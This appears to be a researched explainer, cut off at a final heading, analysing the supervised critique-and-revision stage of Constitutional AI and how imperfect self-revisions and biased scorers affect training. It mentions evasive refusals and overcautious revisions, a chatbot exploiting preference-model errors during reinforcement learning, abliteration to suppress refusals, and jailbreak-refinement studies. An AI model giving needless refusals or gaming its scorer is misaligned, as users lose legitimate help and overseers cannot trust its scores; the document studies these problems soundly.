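# What the supervised stage of Constitutional AI shows about training on imperfect self-revisions

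## How does the supervised stage of Constitutional AI work?

Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022, is a method for training language models to avoid harmful answers. At the time, developers relied on people to compare thousands of answers and pick the worse ones. Anthropic instead wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a language model apply them to its own output. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and Anthropic then trains another model to imitate the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI judges which of two answers is less harmful, and Anthropic uses those judgements for further training.

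Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, read samples of the model's critiques and found that many were inaccurate or overstated. They describe no step in which a person or program checked the model's rewritten answers before training. Even so, crowdworkers judged the model trained on those answers less harmful than the model that wrote them.

The question still matters in practice because developers now train on a great deal of model-written text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that Constitutional AI is known mostly for its reinforcement learning half, but that developers use the supervised half's method of generating data throughout the later phases of training. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude, its family of models, it wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" and that a document explaining the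 reasons for its values had replaced the list of standalone principles. Claude still uses the constitution to write training data, including model answers.

### Fine-tuning, human feedback and red-team prompts

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents rather than answering people. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with governors, executive orders and other scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

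Fine-tuning is further training of this sort, on a smaller and more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts together with answers to imitate, and adjusts the model so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the training lowers the quantity

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)],

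where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of what precedes it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call this imitation learning. The formula has no term for quality. It treats every answer in the data as a correct one, and a developer who puts a bad answer in has no way of telling the model that it is bad.

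Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does use judgements of quality. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version. Crowdworkers talk with a chatbot and choose between two answers at each turn. A separate preference model learns from these choices to give the preferred answer a higher score. The chatbot then answers many prompts, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards answers that the preference model scores highly, with a small penalty for departing from its original behaviour.

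Anthropic collected its comparisons in two pools. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot and chose the *more harmful* answer, which the researchers counted as the losing one. The first batch had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Two kinds of model trained on this data matter for Constitutional AI. The helpful RLHF model learned only from the helpfulness comparisons, and people could lead it into harmful answers far more easily. The HH RLHF model learned from both pools and was safer, but it often gave evasive responses, which were stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" with no engagement or explanation. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to the data, because a flat refusal is enough to score well on a hostile prompt, and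 comparisons that pick out the worse answer do little to show what a thoughtful one would look like. Constitutional AI was meant to produce a model that explains its objections, without using any human labels of harm.

The hostile prompts are called red-team prompts, after the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in open-ended conversation. The instructions were to be creative, keep to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity, and the crowdworkers decided for themselves what counted as "harmful". The released collection contains 38,961 attacks, which range from attempts to draw out offensive language to subtler requests for unethical help. Around 50 people wrote some 80% of them, so the prompts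 reflect a fairly small group's idea of a harmful conversation.

### From a harmful answer to a training example

The supervised stage begins with the helpful RLHF model. It suits the purpose because it tends to comply with red-team prompts, producing harmful answers to work on. It also follows instructions, so it can criticise and rewrite those answers on request. Bai and colleagues illustrate the process with the prompt "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" The model's first answer (revision 0) agrees to help and recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack.

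The researchers' software then adds a critique request to the conversation, a fixed instruction to identify specific ways in which the last answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The software then adds a revision request, an instruction to rewrite the answer without any such content. The revised answer opens with "Hacking into your neighbor's wifi is an invasion of their privacy", advises strongly against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

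A prompt followed by a revision has the same format as a prompt followed by a first answer, so the model can criticise the revision and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran this cycle four times for each prompt.

Each principle consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. There were 16 principles, and the software drew one at random for each cycle, independently of earlier draws. Many are general variations on the request in the wifi example. Others focus on one concern: whether the answer would suit young children, whether it carries any gender bias, whether it gives help with theft or hacking, or whether it sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. The draw did not depend on the prompt, so the wifi question was as likely to be paired with the principle on gender bias as with the one on crime. Bai and colleagues say they picked the principles in an ad hoc way, for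 research purposes.

Given only instructions, the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. To address this, the researchers placed a few worked examples, all in the same format, before the conversation, a technique called few-shot prompting. Those examples and the 16 principles were the only human supervision of harmlessness in the process.

Once the cycles are finished, the researchers pair each red-team prompt directly with a revision, as though the model had given that answer straight away, and drop everything in between. In the wifi case, the training example consists of the question and the warning, without the app recommendation or the critique. A mistaken critique can therefore affect the trained model only through the revision that follows it.

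The helpful RLHF model writes the answers, critiques and revisions, but it is not trained further. Bai and colleagues instead used the revisions to fine-tune a pre-trained model with no previous training as an assistant, producing SL-CAI (SL stands for supervised learning). The abstract in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* announcement of 15 December 2022 mentions fine-tuning "the original model", which a reader could take to mean the helpful RLHF model, but the methods section specifies a *pre-trained* model (italics in the original).

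SL-CAI was trained from a pretrained model rather than from the helpful RLHF model, so it had no habit of compliance from RLHF to unlearn. But it did have to learn from scratch how to behave as an assistant, and training only on warnings about hacking and theft would have been a poor way to teach it that. Bai and colleagues therefore mixed in the helpful RLHF model's answers to ordinary requests, to retain as much of that model's helpfulness as they could.

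Bai and colleagues describe no step in the supervised stage that removes bad revisions before training. Anthropic already had a method that could have been used for this. In rejection sampling, which Ganguli and colleagues had tried as a safety measure, a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a preference model ranks them, and the user sees only the two ranked least harmful. Bai and colleagues did score revisions with preference models, but as a measurement, and they do not report using the scores to choose training examples. Doing so would have undercut the experiment, which aimed to manage without human labels of harm, because the preference models had been trained on such labels.

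### The training data

Bai and colleagues report the number of prompts and the number of answers they sampled for each. The last column below is the product of these two numbers, assuming every sampled answer was used in training.

| Prompts | Number of prompts | Answers per prompt | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team, by crowdworkers | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 |
| Red-team, by a language model | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 |
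| Helpfulness, by crowdworkers | 135,296 | 2 ordinary answers | 270,592 |
| Total | 318,127 | | 1,001,916 |

There are 182,831 red-team prompts, with 731,324 revisions. Of these prompts, 42,496 came from crowdworkers. That number differs from the 38,961 complete attacks in the released collection partly because each "prompt" is a partial conversation. For the remaining 140,335, the researchers showed a pretrained model a few examples and had it write more. A language model therefore wrote about 77% of the red-team prompts and all of the revisions. The helpfulness prompts all came from people.

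The table suggests that all four revisions went into the training, but Bai and colleagues describe this inconsistently. In the introduction, they write of fine-tuning on the "final revised responses", which would mean one revision per prompt, and Lambert describes the method that way. In the methods section, they write of revisions "from all revisional steps". The methods section is probably more accurate, because the researchers also describe training a series of models, SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, each on the revisions up to and including the one in its name. That description only makes sense if the earlier revisions stay in the data.

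The choice considerably changes what the model learned from. Using all four revisions gives roughly a million examples, about 73% of them revisions and the rest ordinary helpful answers, while using only the last gives about 453,000 examples, 40% of them revisions. If the data set included all four, three quarters of the revisions were drafts that the helpful RLHF model later rewrote, and SL-CAI learned to imitate those drafts in the same way as the final versions.

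Bai and colleagues trained the model for one epoch (a single pass through the data), in batches of 1,024 sequences, at a constant learning rate half that used in pretraining. If each sequence held one example, training took only about 980 updates.

The researchers sampled at temperature 1 throughout. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it, while lower settings favour the most likely tokens and make the text more uniform. Sampling at 1 gives varied revisions, which is useful in training data, but a model that usually revises well will sometimes produce a poor revision by chance. The researchers sampled each revision only once and made no selection afterwards, so the poor revisions stayed in the training data.

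### Preference model scores and Elo scores

Bai and colleagues measured the revisions and the trained models in different ways. For the revisions they used preference model (PM) scores, the same kind of number that serves as the reward in RLHF. A preference model reads a conversation and returns a single number for the answer at the end of it. The number means nothing by itself, and only the gap between two answers can be interpreted. In the earlier RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues give the conversion: if one answer scores d points above another, the preference model predicts that people will prefer it with probability

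1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%.

For the trained models they used Elo scores, a system that began as a way of ranking chess players. Crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their answers at each turn. From the win rates of many such pairings, the researchers work out the set of ratings that fits the results best. A model that stands D points above another should win a share of

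1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their comparisons, so that a lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64%. Here too only differences have meaning, and adding the same amount to every rating would change nothing.

The formulas describe the same curve in different units, and one PM point is worth about 174 Elo points.

| Predicted share of comparisons won | PM score gap | Elo score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
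| 64% | 0.58 | 100 |
| 73% | 1 | 174 |
| 76% | 1.15 | 200 |
| 88% | 2 | 347 |

An Elo score summarises choices that people made, whereas a PM score is a model's prediction of such choices. Using a model makes it practical to score very large numbers of revisions, but its predictions can be wrong. Both scores depend on the judgements of crowdworkers, which were not especially uniform. In the RLHF paper, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

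Both scores are also relative, so a model that wins 64% of comparisons on harmlessness may still give harmful answers quite often if the other model gives worse ones.

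## In what ways were the critiques and revisions imperfect?

A critique and the revision that follows it are separate pieces of text, and either can go wrong without the other. Four kinds of fault need keeping apart, because they affect the training data differently:

- A critique can be wrong. The model objects to something that is not in the answer, exaggerates, or misses the real problem. This matters for training only if it carries over into the revision.
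- A revision can leave the harm in, and the trained model then learns to give harmful answers.
- A revision can spoil a good answer, making it vaguer, preachier or less accurate than the draft it replaces.
- A revision can contain stray text that no user should see, such as a comment on the previous draft.

The flaws that Bai and colleagues document are mainly in the critiques. In the samples they read from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but "often" inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers. They give no error rate for either, and they do not say how many samples they read or what they counted as inaccurate, so "often" could mean a third of the critiques or nine in ten.

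The researchers say little about the harm left in the revisions, and their wording varies. In the methods section, they write that the first revision "almost always removed most aspects of harmfulness". In the appendix on a set of hand-written prompts, they write that it "often removes most harmful content". By either description, some revisions could still have contained harmful content, and the researchers don't report how many did.

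### Four rounds on a question about shoplifting

The appendix gives one example in full. Given the prompt "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?", the helpful RLHF model advised going when the store is busy, taking small items such as candy and batteries, and avoiding anything with a security tag.

In its first critique, the model correctly objected that the response gave practical advice on committing a crime. It added a lesser point, that stealing cheap items like candy and gum could harm lower-income communities and store employees. The first revision removed every tip. It called stealing unethical and illegal, advised strongly against it, and suggested assistance programmes or food banks to anyone struggling to afford groceries.

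In the second critique, the model described this answer as "perfect" and listed its merits. The software still prompted it for a revision, and the model changed a few words.

In its third critique, the model mistakenly wrote that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer's first sentence already did. The model also wrote that the answer should discourage theft more strongly. The new revision warned that theft would harm "others and yourself" and ended with "Please do not commit a crime."

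In the fourth critique, the model wrote that the frank discussion of illegality "may be too intense for young children", though nothing in the conversation suggests that a child is asking. In the last revision, it therefore removed any mention of the law and said only that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

None of the four revisions would help a thief, and all of the gain in safety came from the first. After that, the model mostly reworded a sound answer. The third critique called for a mention of illegality, and the model removed that mention after the fourth. An adult would learn slightly less from the final version than from the first revision, because a mistaken critique made a good answer worse. Bai and colleagues chose the example to illustrate inaccurate criticism, so it does not show how common such cases were.

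### Why the model wrote mistaken critiques

The imaginary children in the fourth critique probably came from the constitution. One of the 16 critique requests is about whether the answer included anything "inappropriate for young children". The appendix does not show which principles the software drew for the shoplifting prompt, but this one fits the critique closely. If every principle was equally likely, the chance of drawing this one at least once in four rounds was 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%, for any prompt, regardless of who was supposed to be asking.

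The wording of the critique requests also encourages exaggeration. Four of them ask the model for the "strongest argument" it can give, for example that something in its answer "could be interpreted as misogynistic". Others tell it to identify "specific ways" in which its last answer is harmful, which presumes that the answer is harmful. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to object even when nothing is wrong with the answer, so some of the overstatement is better described as compliance than as bad judgement.

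The researchers' worked examples were also flawed. In one, about burning down a house for the insurance money, the critique says that arson "should be condoned", evidently a slip for "condemned". In another, a user asks whether consent is necessary every time during sex, and the critique faults the answer for not mentioning underage children, whom the user had not brought up. Both revisions correct the main problem but leave part of the critique unaddressed. The model therefore saw critiques that overreach and revisions that follow them only loosely every time it critiqued and revised a response. This may have limited the damage from its own bad critiques, although Bai and colleagues did not test this.

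Drawing principles at random creates a more serious problem when the principle is unrelated to the harm. Four of the 16 critique requests do not mention harm, danger, crime or ethics. They cover prejudice and social propriety, suitability for children, empathy, and misogyny.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with few safeguards, produced a clear example of a flawed critique and revision in 2024. When asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, it generated a condemnation of theft followed by a four-step plan labelled hypothetical. The next instruction was to check the answer for misogyny. The critique reported no direct evidence of any, but suggested that the word "distraction" might hint at using a woman to draw attention away, a reading it described as far-fetched. The revision was presented as free of any hint of misogyny, but it still explained the theft in four steps and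 omitted the opening condemnation. Training a model on the original question paired with this revision would teach it to explain how to steal a phone.

In this case, the critique was fair given the instruction, but the revision was harmful. With the shoplifting prompt, the model wrote mistaken critiques but harmless revisions. The accuracy of the critiques is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the training data, and the finding that many critiques were wrong is not enough to determine how many revisions were wrong.

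Repeating the cycle partly protects against drawing an irrelevant principle. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, the chance that all four draws come from the four narrow requests is only 1 in 256. But one draw in four comes from them, so the 52-billion-parameter model would have written about 45,700 first revisions under a request that does not mention harm or crime. If all four revisions went into training, the data still contained the earlier failures that later revisions corrected. First revisions reportedly "almost always" removed most of the harm, which suggests that this larger model usually dealt with an obvious crime whatever it had been asked to look for. The worked examples may have helped, since four of the five use a broad request about harm.

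### Harm that survives revision

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) looked more closely at revisions that fail in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Llama trained to reason at length using output from DeepSeek-R1. These models normally refuse harmful requests, which would leave nothing to revise, so the researchers suppressed the refusals with abliteration, a technique that removes a single direction from a model's internal activity. They gave each model 90 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, spread evenly over six categories. Each model answered, criticised its answer and rewrote it once, following fixed instructions instead of randomly drawn principles.

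The two Llama-based models reduced harm the most, and the reasoning model eliminated it in several categories. Gemma and Qwen improved much less. When their revisions failed, it was mostly because their critiques had not identified the harm. When Llama 3.1 failed, it had often identified the harm but kept the dangerous content and surrounded it with warnings. The reasoning model failed in both ways. Some critiques even suggested improvements to the harmful answer, which could have made the revision more dangerous than the original.

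A model could fail to detect harm even when it had the relevant knowledge. After abliteration, which suppresses refusals, Qwen still scored 82% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, down from 90%. But when asked directly whether a described action was wrong, it almost always answered "no", and its score on that test fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance. This limits what the study shows about Anthropic's experiment, because abliteration seems to have damaged the moral judgement of Qwen and, to a lesser degree, Gemma, whereas Anthropic's helpful RLHF model had not been modified in this way. Chacón Menke and Phan also did not train a model on the revisions, so they could not observe what a model learns from harmful content accompanied by warnings.

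Some evidence from inside a model suggests that self-correction can be this shallow. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B repeatedly revise text to make it less toxic, and the output's measured toxicity fell over several rounds. But the similarity between the model's internal activity and a direction associated with toxicity fell only from about 1.03 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers hypothesise that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to more acceptable wording, without much ability to recognise or remove what is objectionable. A small change along one measured direction is not enough to confirm this.

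The best figures on how often harm survives all four rounds come from *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran Anthropic's critique and revision procedure on 1,000 adversarial prompts, using its original worked examples and adding an instruction to reason step by step. They chose disguised requests because recent models recognise and refuse blunter ones. They also tested a rival method, in which they sorted each prompt by type of offence, showed the model the matching articles of the French penal code, and ran a single round. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged which answers were harmful.

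| Model | Harmful at first | Harmful after four Constitutional AI rounds | Harmful after one round with matching laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Revision removed most of the harm but left between one in seven and three in ten answers harmful. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, the share still harmful after four rounds was higher, at 19.2% for both Gemini and Qwen and 42.8% for Mistral. The harmful rates may also include some answers that were merely useless. The judges gave each method a separate pass rate that took usefulness into account, and in every case the two rates add up to exactly 100%, which is unlikely if they measure different things.

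The advantage of the matching laws is consistent with the complaint about random principles but does not prove it, because Delage and colleagues also used a stricter revision request. It ruled out harmful content even in fiction, and that alone could account for part of the gap. They too trained no model. Their percentages come from other models and harder prompts, so they cannot be used as the error rate missing from 2022, but they do make it unlikely that such a procedure, left unchecked, yields only harmless text.

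### Good answers spoiled, and stray text

In three of the four rounds, the model starts from an answer it has already revised. If the first round usually removes most of the harm, later rounds can improve the answer only slightly and may make it worse.

In two of the researchers' five worked examples, the draft is already good. One discourages a user from setting fire to a former boss's car, and the other responds to a hostile remark about poor people. In both, the critique is favorable and the revision repeats the draft word for word, so the model had examples of changing nothing. Bai and colleagues do not report how often the model left a draft unchanged, or how often it made a good answer worse. Chacón Menke and Phan found in early trials that their models could flag harmless answers and alter them needlessly. They prevented this by explicitly listing the types of harm in the critique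 request and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary".

Revisions that make an answer worse are easier to count when each answer is either right or wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B turned 44 of its 230 correct answers (19.1%) into wrong ones on a second attempt. Its overall accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it also fixed 381 wrong answers. An improved average can therefore hide many revisions that made answers worse. The same could be true of harmlessness, although the arithmetic results give no basis for guessing the rate.

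In 2022, the risk of stray text came from the model's tendency to mix up critiques and revisions. If a critique had entered the training data as a revision, SL-CAI would have learned to answer users' questions with remarks about "the assistant's last response". Bai and colleagues do not report how often the model still made this mistake after they added the worked examples.

Smaller models needed similar help. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a guide from a company that hosts open models, warns of revisions that begin with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". The company's engineers wrote their own worked examples to suppress these phrases, because their model differed so much from Anthropic's. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, found repeated emojis in many revisions by Llama 3-8B. These faults are the easiest to catch, since a simple program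 can search for a stock phrase or a run of emojis. Finding a theft plan behind a polite warning requires a judgement about harm.

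## What do the rising harmlessness scores show?

Anthropic's experiment used preference models to judge harm. Bai and colleagues had helpful RLHF models answer a set of red-team prompts and revise each answer four times. They then scored every version with three 52-billion-parameter preference models. All three learned only from human comparisons, but each from a different selection.

| Comparisons behind the preference model | Average score from revision 0 to revision 4 |
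|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | Rises at every round |
| Helpfulness only | Falls |
| Both | Rises at every round |

The researchers present these results as curves and do not state the size of any gain in the text. They took the rising harmlessness scores as a sign that further revisions are worthwhile, but warned that the scores should be taken "with a grain of salt". In the samples they read, the improvement was more concentrated in the first revision, which usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions made only minor improvements that were hard to see.

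### Why the helpfulness scores fell

On these prompts, the fall in helpfulness is largely the same change as the rise in harmlessness, measured by the opposite standard, rather than a separate drawback of revision. Someone who asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi gets the most help from working instructions. In their April 2022 RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues trained a preference model only on helpfulness comparisons and tested it on pairs of answers to hostile prompts. It gave the less harmful answer the higher score significantly less often than chance. A revision that removes the instructions should therefore get a lower score from such a model, even when it is exactly what the developer wants.

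The starting scores may also have been inflated. Anthropic had trained the helpful RLHF model to get high scores from a helpfulness preference model, so its first answers probably suited preference models unusually well.

Some of the fall may still reflect real damage. A revision that removes a burglary tip and one that removes a useful fact about the law could both score lower, and the average doesn't show how much of the fall comes from each. Every prompt in this test was hostile, so the fall isn't evidence about ordinary requests. That evidence comes from human ratings of the trained models.

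The rise in the combined score doesn't necessarily show that the revisions gained more in harmlessness than they lost in helpfulness. The RLHF paper suggests that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons may in effect learn to sort prompts into ordinary and hostile ones and apply the matching standard to each. If so, the combined model was mostly scoring harmlessness here. It was also trained on human harmlessness comparisons, so its agreement with the harmlessness-only model adds little independent support.

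### More principles, but no higher scores

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles in the constitution. Revisions written under a larger constitution scored no better on harmlessness than those written under a smaller one. This is unsurprising because many of the 16 principles are variations on one general request to remove harmful content.

The result is mildly reassuring about the narrow principles, such as the one on misogyny. If irrelevant requests had often left criminal content unrevised, adding more of them should have lowered the average harmlessness score. However, the researchers do not say which principles were in the smaller sets, so those sets may have contained the same proportion of narrow requests.

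The researchers kept all 16 principles because more varied revisions give the model a wider range of behaviour to explore in the reinforcement learning stage. The evidence for this benefit is thin. In the caption to the results, they report greater diversity as a finding, but in the main text they say that they expected it and had not studied it quantitatively.

### Evidence for the first gain

The harmlessness scorer was reasonably independent of the revisions. It was trained on crowdworkers' choices, and the model that wrote the revisions had never been trained on the choices about harmlessness. This is better than having a model grade its own rewrites, because the scorer and the reviser are less likely to make the same mistakes about harm.

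Anthropic also used every revision it sampled, as far as the paper describes, so selection for high scores did not inflate the harmlessness results. To see how selection inflates scores, suppose that a model writes 16 equally good answers and that the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution. The top answer's score will exceed its true value by about 1.8 standard deviations of the error on average, because picking the highest score favours answers that the scorer overrates. Training a model to maximise the scores creates a similar problem, which arises mainly from the scorer's mistakes about the best answers, according to the theoretical analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025).

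There is also some evidence that Anthropic's preference models could separate harmful text from harmless text outside their own training data. In the RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues tested one on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a few thousand conversations in which each AI reply is labelled harmful or not harmful. The replies labelled harmful scored significantly lower, even though they probably differed a good deal from the answers the preference model was trained on.

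The preference model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities closely matched how often people agreed with it. The one trained on both kinds of comparison was slightly under-confident, so people agreed with it a little more often than its score gaps implied. For a typical pair of answers, its scores would therefore understate the difference. The calibration results do not cover a model trained only on harmlessness, the kind that produced the main result in the Constitutional AI paper.

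There is strong evidence that the first revision made answers less harmful on average. It typically replaced an answer that helped with something harmful with one that did not. A scorer trained on tens of thousands of human choices about harm should detect a change that large, and the researchers saw the same change when they read the samples. The revisions were also rarely evasive, so the gain did not come simply from stock refusals.

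### Problems at the top of the scale

Scoring becomes much harder after a successful first revision, because the two answers being compared both decline to help and differ in tone, detail or emphasis. Bai and colleagues caution that preference model scores become less calibrated at high values, and cite their earlier work as evidence.

Much of that evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to raise its score from one of these models. Both scores rose at first, but later the score from the unused preference model fell behind, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to exploit errors in the one used for training. In another test, a preference model predicted significantly higher Elo scores for successive versions of a chatbot than crowdworkers' choices produced.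 Part of that gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used for scoring.

These failures do not transfer directly to the revisions, because no one trained the revising model to raise its harmlessness score. The more relevant weakness is that the preference models had too few good answers to learn from. When the researchers tested only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the models agreed with people less often as the threshold rose. Some of this decline is expected, because two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores, and a perfectly calibrated model should be right only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2 points. The researchers also suspected that differences between sophisticated answers are harder to judge, and that their data contained few very good examples.

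For helpfulness, they partly remedied this by collecting comparisons between better answers. They added about 52,000 comparisons using rejection sampling and another 22,000 using newer chatbots. For harmlessness, they added 2,000 using rejection sampling and none using newer chatbots. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons in that paper therefore involve answers from an early model, which was much weaker than its successors.

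An outside audit found few good answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of a pair, a tenth of the total in the public data, and sorted them by what the model had done.

| Type of preferred conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| The model refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
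| The model failed to perform, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| The model gave a harmful answer, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

If the sample is representative, only about 5,000 of the 42,000 preferred conversations contain the sort of answer that Constitutional AI aims for. Pairs with such an answer on *both* sides, which would train a scorer to rank a first revision against a fourth, must be rarer still. A scorer can learn a lot from this data about the difference between a theft plan and a failure to produce one, but much less about the difference between a good explanation and a slightly better one.

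### What the later gains might be measuring

The scorers were probably also biased towards evasive responses, since they learned from the same kind of harmlessness comparisons as the evasive HH RLHF model. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues concede that data from this period likely caused their preference models to reward evasiveness. When they later had people compare the trained models, they changed the instructions to favour explanations over evasion, but the scores for the revisions still reflect the older standard.

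This bias casts little doubt on the first gain, since the revisions seldom used stock refusals, but it is more worrying for the later rounds. An answer that becomes a little vaguer or more disapproving each time, much as the shoplifting answer lost its mention of the law, might score higher without becoming any safer. Bai and colleagues do not report whether answers changed this way, so this is only a possible explanation.

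More recent work shows that a scorer can be good at large distinctions and poor at small ones. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use separate measures for the two abilities. "Discriminative ability" is the probability that a better answer gets a higher score, and "specificity" is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. They model the score of an answer as

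score = s × u + d + η,

where u is the answer's true quality as a whole number, s is the distance between neighbouring quality levels, d is a constant and η is an error that depends on the answer. If η always stays between −s/2 and s/2, a better answer always outscores a worse one. Two equally good answers will nevertheless almost always get different scores. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, the share of equally good pairs that differ by more than a fraction ε of s is (1 − ε)². So a quarter of them differ by more than half a quality level.

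In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the prompt asks for any winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model called Skywork gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored lower than Jack Sock, a wrong answer, who got −18.8. The researchers did not test Anthropic's preference models, which are older than the ones they studied.

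Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out over a large set of prompts, so they would be unlikely to raise the average at every round. Errors that follow some feature of the text could. For example, if the model makes its answers more cautious with each revision and the scorer gives extra points for caution, the average will climb steadily even if the answers get no safer. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that such errors can be regular enough for a model to learn and exploit.

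The later gains could also be real but confined to a few prompts. Suppose the first revision fixes 90 answers out of 100 and the next three rounds fix another 5. The average score should rise over those later rounds, but someone who reads a handful of samples will mostly see good answers changing by a few words. In that case, both the scores and the researchers' impressions would be correct.

Studies that count successes after each round give mixed support for this. *Break the Breakout* (2024) had language models repeatedly refine their answers to prompts designed to get round their safeguards, and measured how often the attacks still succeeded. Every round helped, and the improvement levelled off only after about the fourth, but the success rate never reached zero. In *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), which studied AI-assisted mental health support, most of the improvement came in the first round. Later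 revisions tended to add generic phrasing, and the scores for counselling quality showed no further statistically significant gain.

Both studies stopped revising an answer once it was good enough, so later rounds changed only the answers that still fell short. Anthropic's software revised every answer four times, so later rounds could repair bad answers but also damage good ones. The average score combines the two effects.

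### How many revisions failed?

Even if the scorer were perfectly accurate, an average would not show how the gains are distributed. The average gain is 2 points if 100 revisions each score 2 points higher than the original answers, but it is also 2 if 80 revisions gain 3 points and the other 20 lose 2. In the second case, one revision in five is worse than the answer it replaced.

The scores are only relative, so a developer who wanted to turn them into a failure count would need people to label some answers before choosing a cut-off. Bai and colleagues had a model that predicted harm on a fixed scale from 0 to 4, but they report its scores only for trained models, not for revisions.

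In a 2026 experiment, Delage and colleagues counted harmful answers, using GPT-5 as the judge. After four rounds of critique and revision, between 14.5% and 29.5% of answers were still harmful. These are shares of all the prompts, including those that the model had answered harmlessly at first. The number of harmful answers fell by a net 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 74% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 63% for Mistral 7B. An average harmlessness score would probably have risen sharply in all three cases without showing how many answers were still harmful.

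The published rates cover only the first answer and the one after the fourth round, so the experiment cannot show which round produced the improvement.

The choice of judge matters more than the sample size. With 1,000 prompts, Mistral's final rate has a sampling margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, whereas changing the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 13 points.

AI judges can make the same mistake as a preference model that rewards cautious wording. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on answers to 576 safety-related prompts. In one test, they put an apology in front of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked the judges which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but most judges favoured the version with the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, that version's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. The effect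 was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, where adding apologies shifted the win rate by at most 15 points. One judge, Command R, marked apologies down.

Revision tends to add this sort of language, and Llama 3.1 sometimes kept dangerous content and surrounded it with warnings. If GPT-5 had the same weakness, it would have passed some of those answers, and the true failure rates would be higher than reported. However, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their judges also compared pairs of answers, whereas Delage and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each answer. They also had the judges reason step by step and reviewed the justifications by hand, which should have caught some of the cruder errors.

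The missing figure for Anthropic's own revisions would have been fairly easy to obtain. By having people label 1,000 random first revisions and 1,000 random fourth revisions as harmful or harmless, the researchers could have estimated both failure rates to within about 3 percentage points and seen whether the last three rounds removed any harm left by the first.

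## Does the critique help, or is asking for a revision enough?

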